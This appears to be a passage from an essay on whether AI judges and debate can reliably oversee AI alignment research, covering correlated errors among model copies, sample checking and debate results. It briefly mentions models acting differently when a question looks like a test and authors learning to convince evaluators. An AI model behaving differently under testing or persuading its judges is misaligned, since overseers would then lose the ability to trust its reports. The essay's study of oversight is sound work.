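Science itself is the counterexample that Bowkis and colleagues have to address. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing usually corrects such errors, but share Shimi's worry that alignment researchers may not get a second attempt. The main disagreement is over whether future systems will first fail in small and harmless ways, which would let researchers learn from the failures as physicists did.

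### Many copies and few opinions

AI systems have no guild, teachers or careers to protect, and users can ask a rival model for a second opinion without first having to recant. Blind testing is also easier. Freeman and Pretty had to wait for dentists to complete questionnaires, but a tester can give a model the same case a thousand times in different words, or include an answer known to be wrong, and have the results the same day. The results may still mislead if the model responds differently when a question looks like a test.

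The main weakness of AI judges is that many can be copies of one model, which tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two of *n* judges have correlation ρ, the judges' average is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are about as reliable as two independent judges. Errors should be less correlated between models from different companies, but these models learn from much of the same text. Using more bots didn't improve forecasting either. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best, mainly because it included so many weak ones. Metaculus could pick the ten best only because the questions had resolved.

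Errors could also spread much faster than they did among physicians, who needed a generation to train their successors. The agents in Chen's experiment cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human researchers. A developer could complete the twenty rounds in the table above before an outsider had reviewed one.

People who expect checks to keep pace are partly right, because checking a sample takes no longer when the total grows. If an expert marks 400 answers chosen at random, the estimated error rate will be accurate to within about five percentage points whether the model wrote ten thousand answers or ten million. In the table, a sample of that size in round ten would have shown that about a third of the answers were wrong. The developer would need an expert who doesn't share the judge's errors, and finding one is easy for car sales but hard for the choice of research questions.

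Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that judging work is easier than doing it. For example, most people can tell a good meal from a bad one without being able to cook. Wen's evaluators show that Leike's claim fails when the judge has little time and the author has learned to be convincing.

Giving the evaluator a second, opposing AI may help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The judges could also see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so they had some facts that neither debater could invent. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate in its present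 form can handle evidence with related errors, because two debaters trained alike may both overlook the same flaw.

Researchers could test that doubt by turning some judgments into forecasts. Before a company trains its next model, AI judges and human experts could each predict which safety findings about the current model will still hold for the new one, and anyone could score the predictions a few months later. This would give both groups a track record on a question much closer to alignment than car sales, though it would not settle what happens with a system too dangerous to test.
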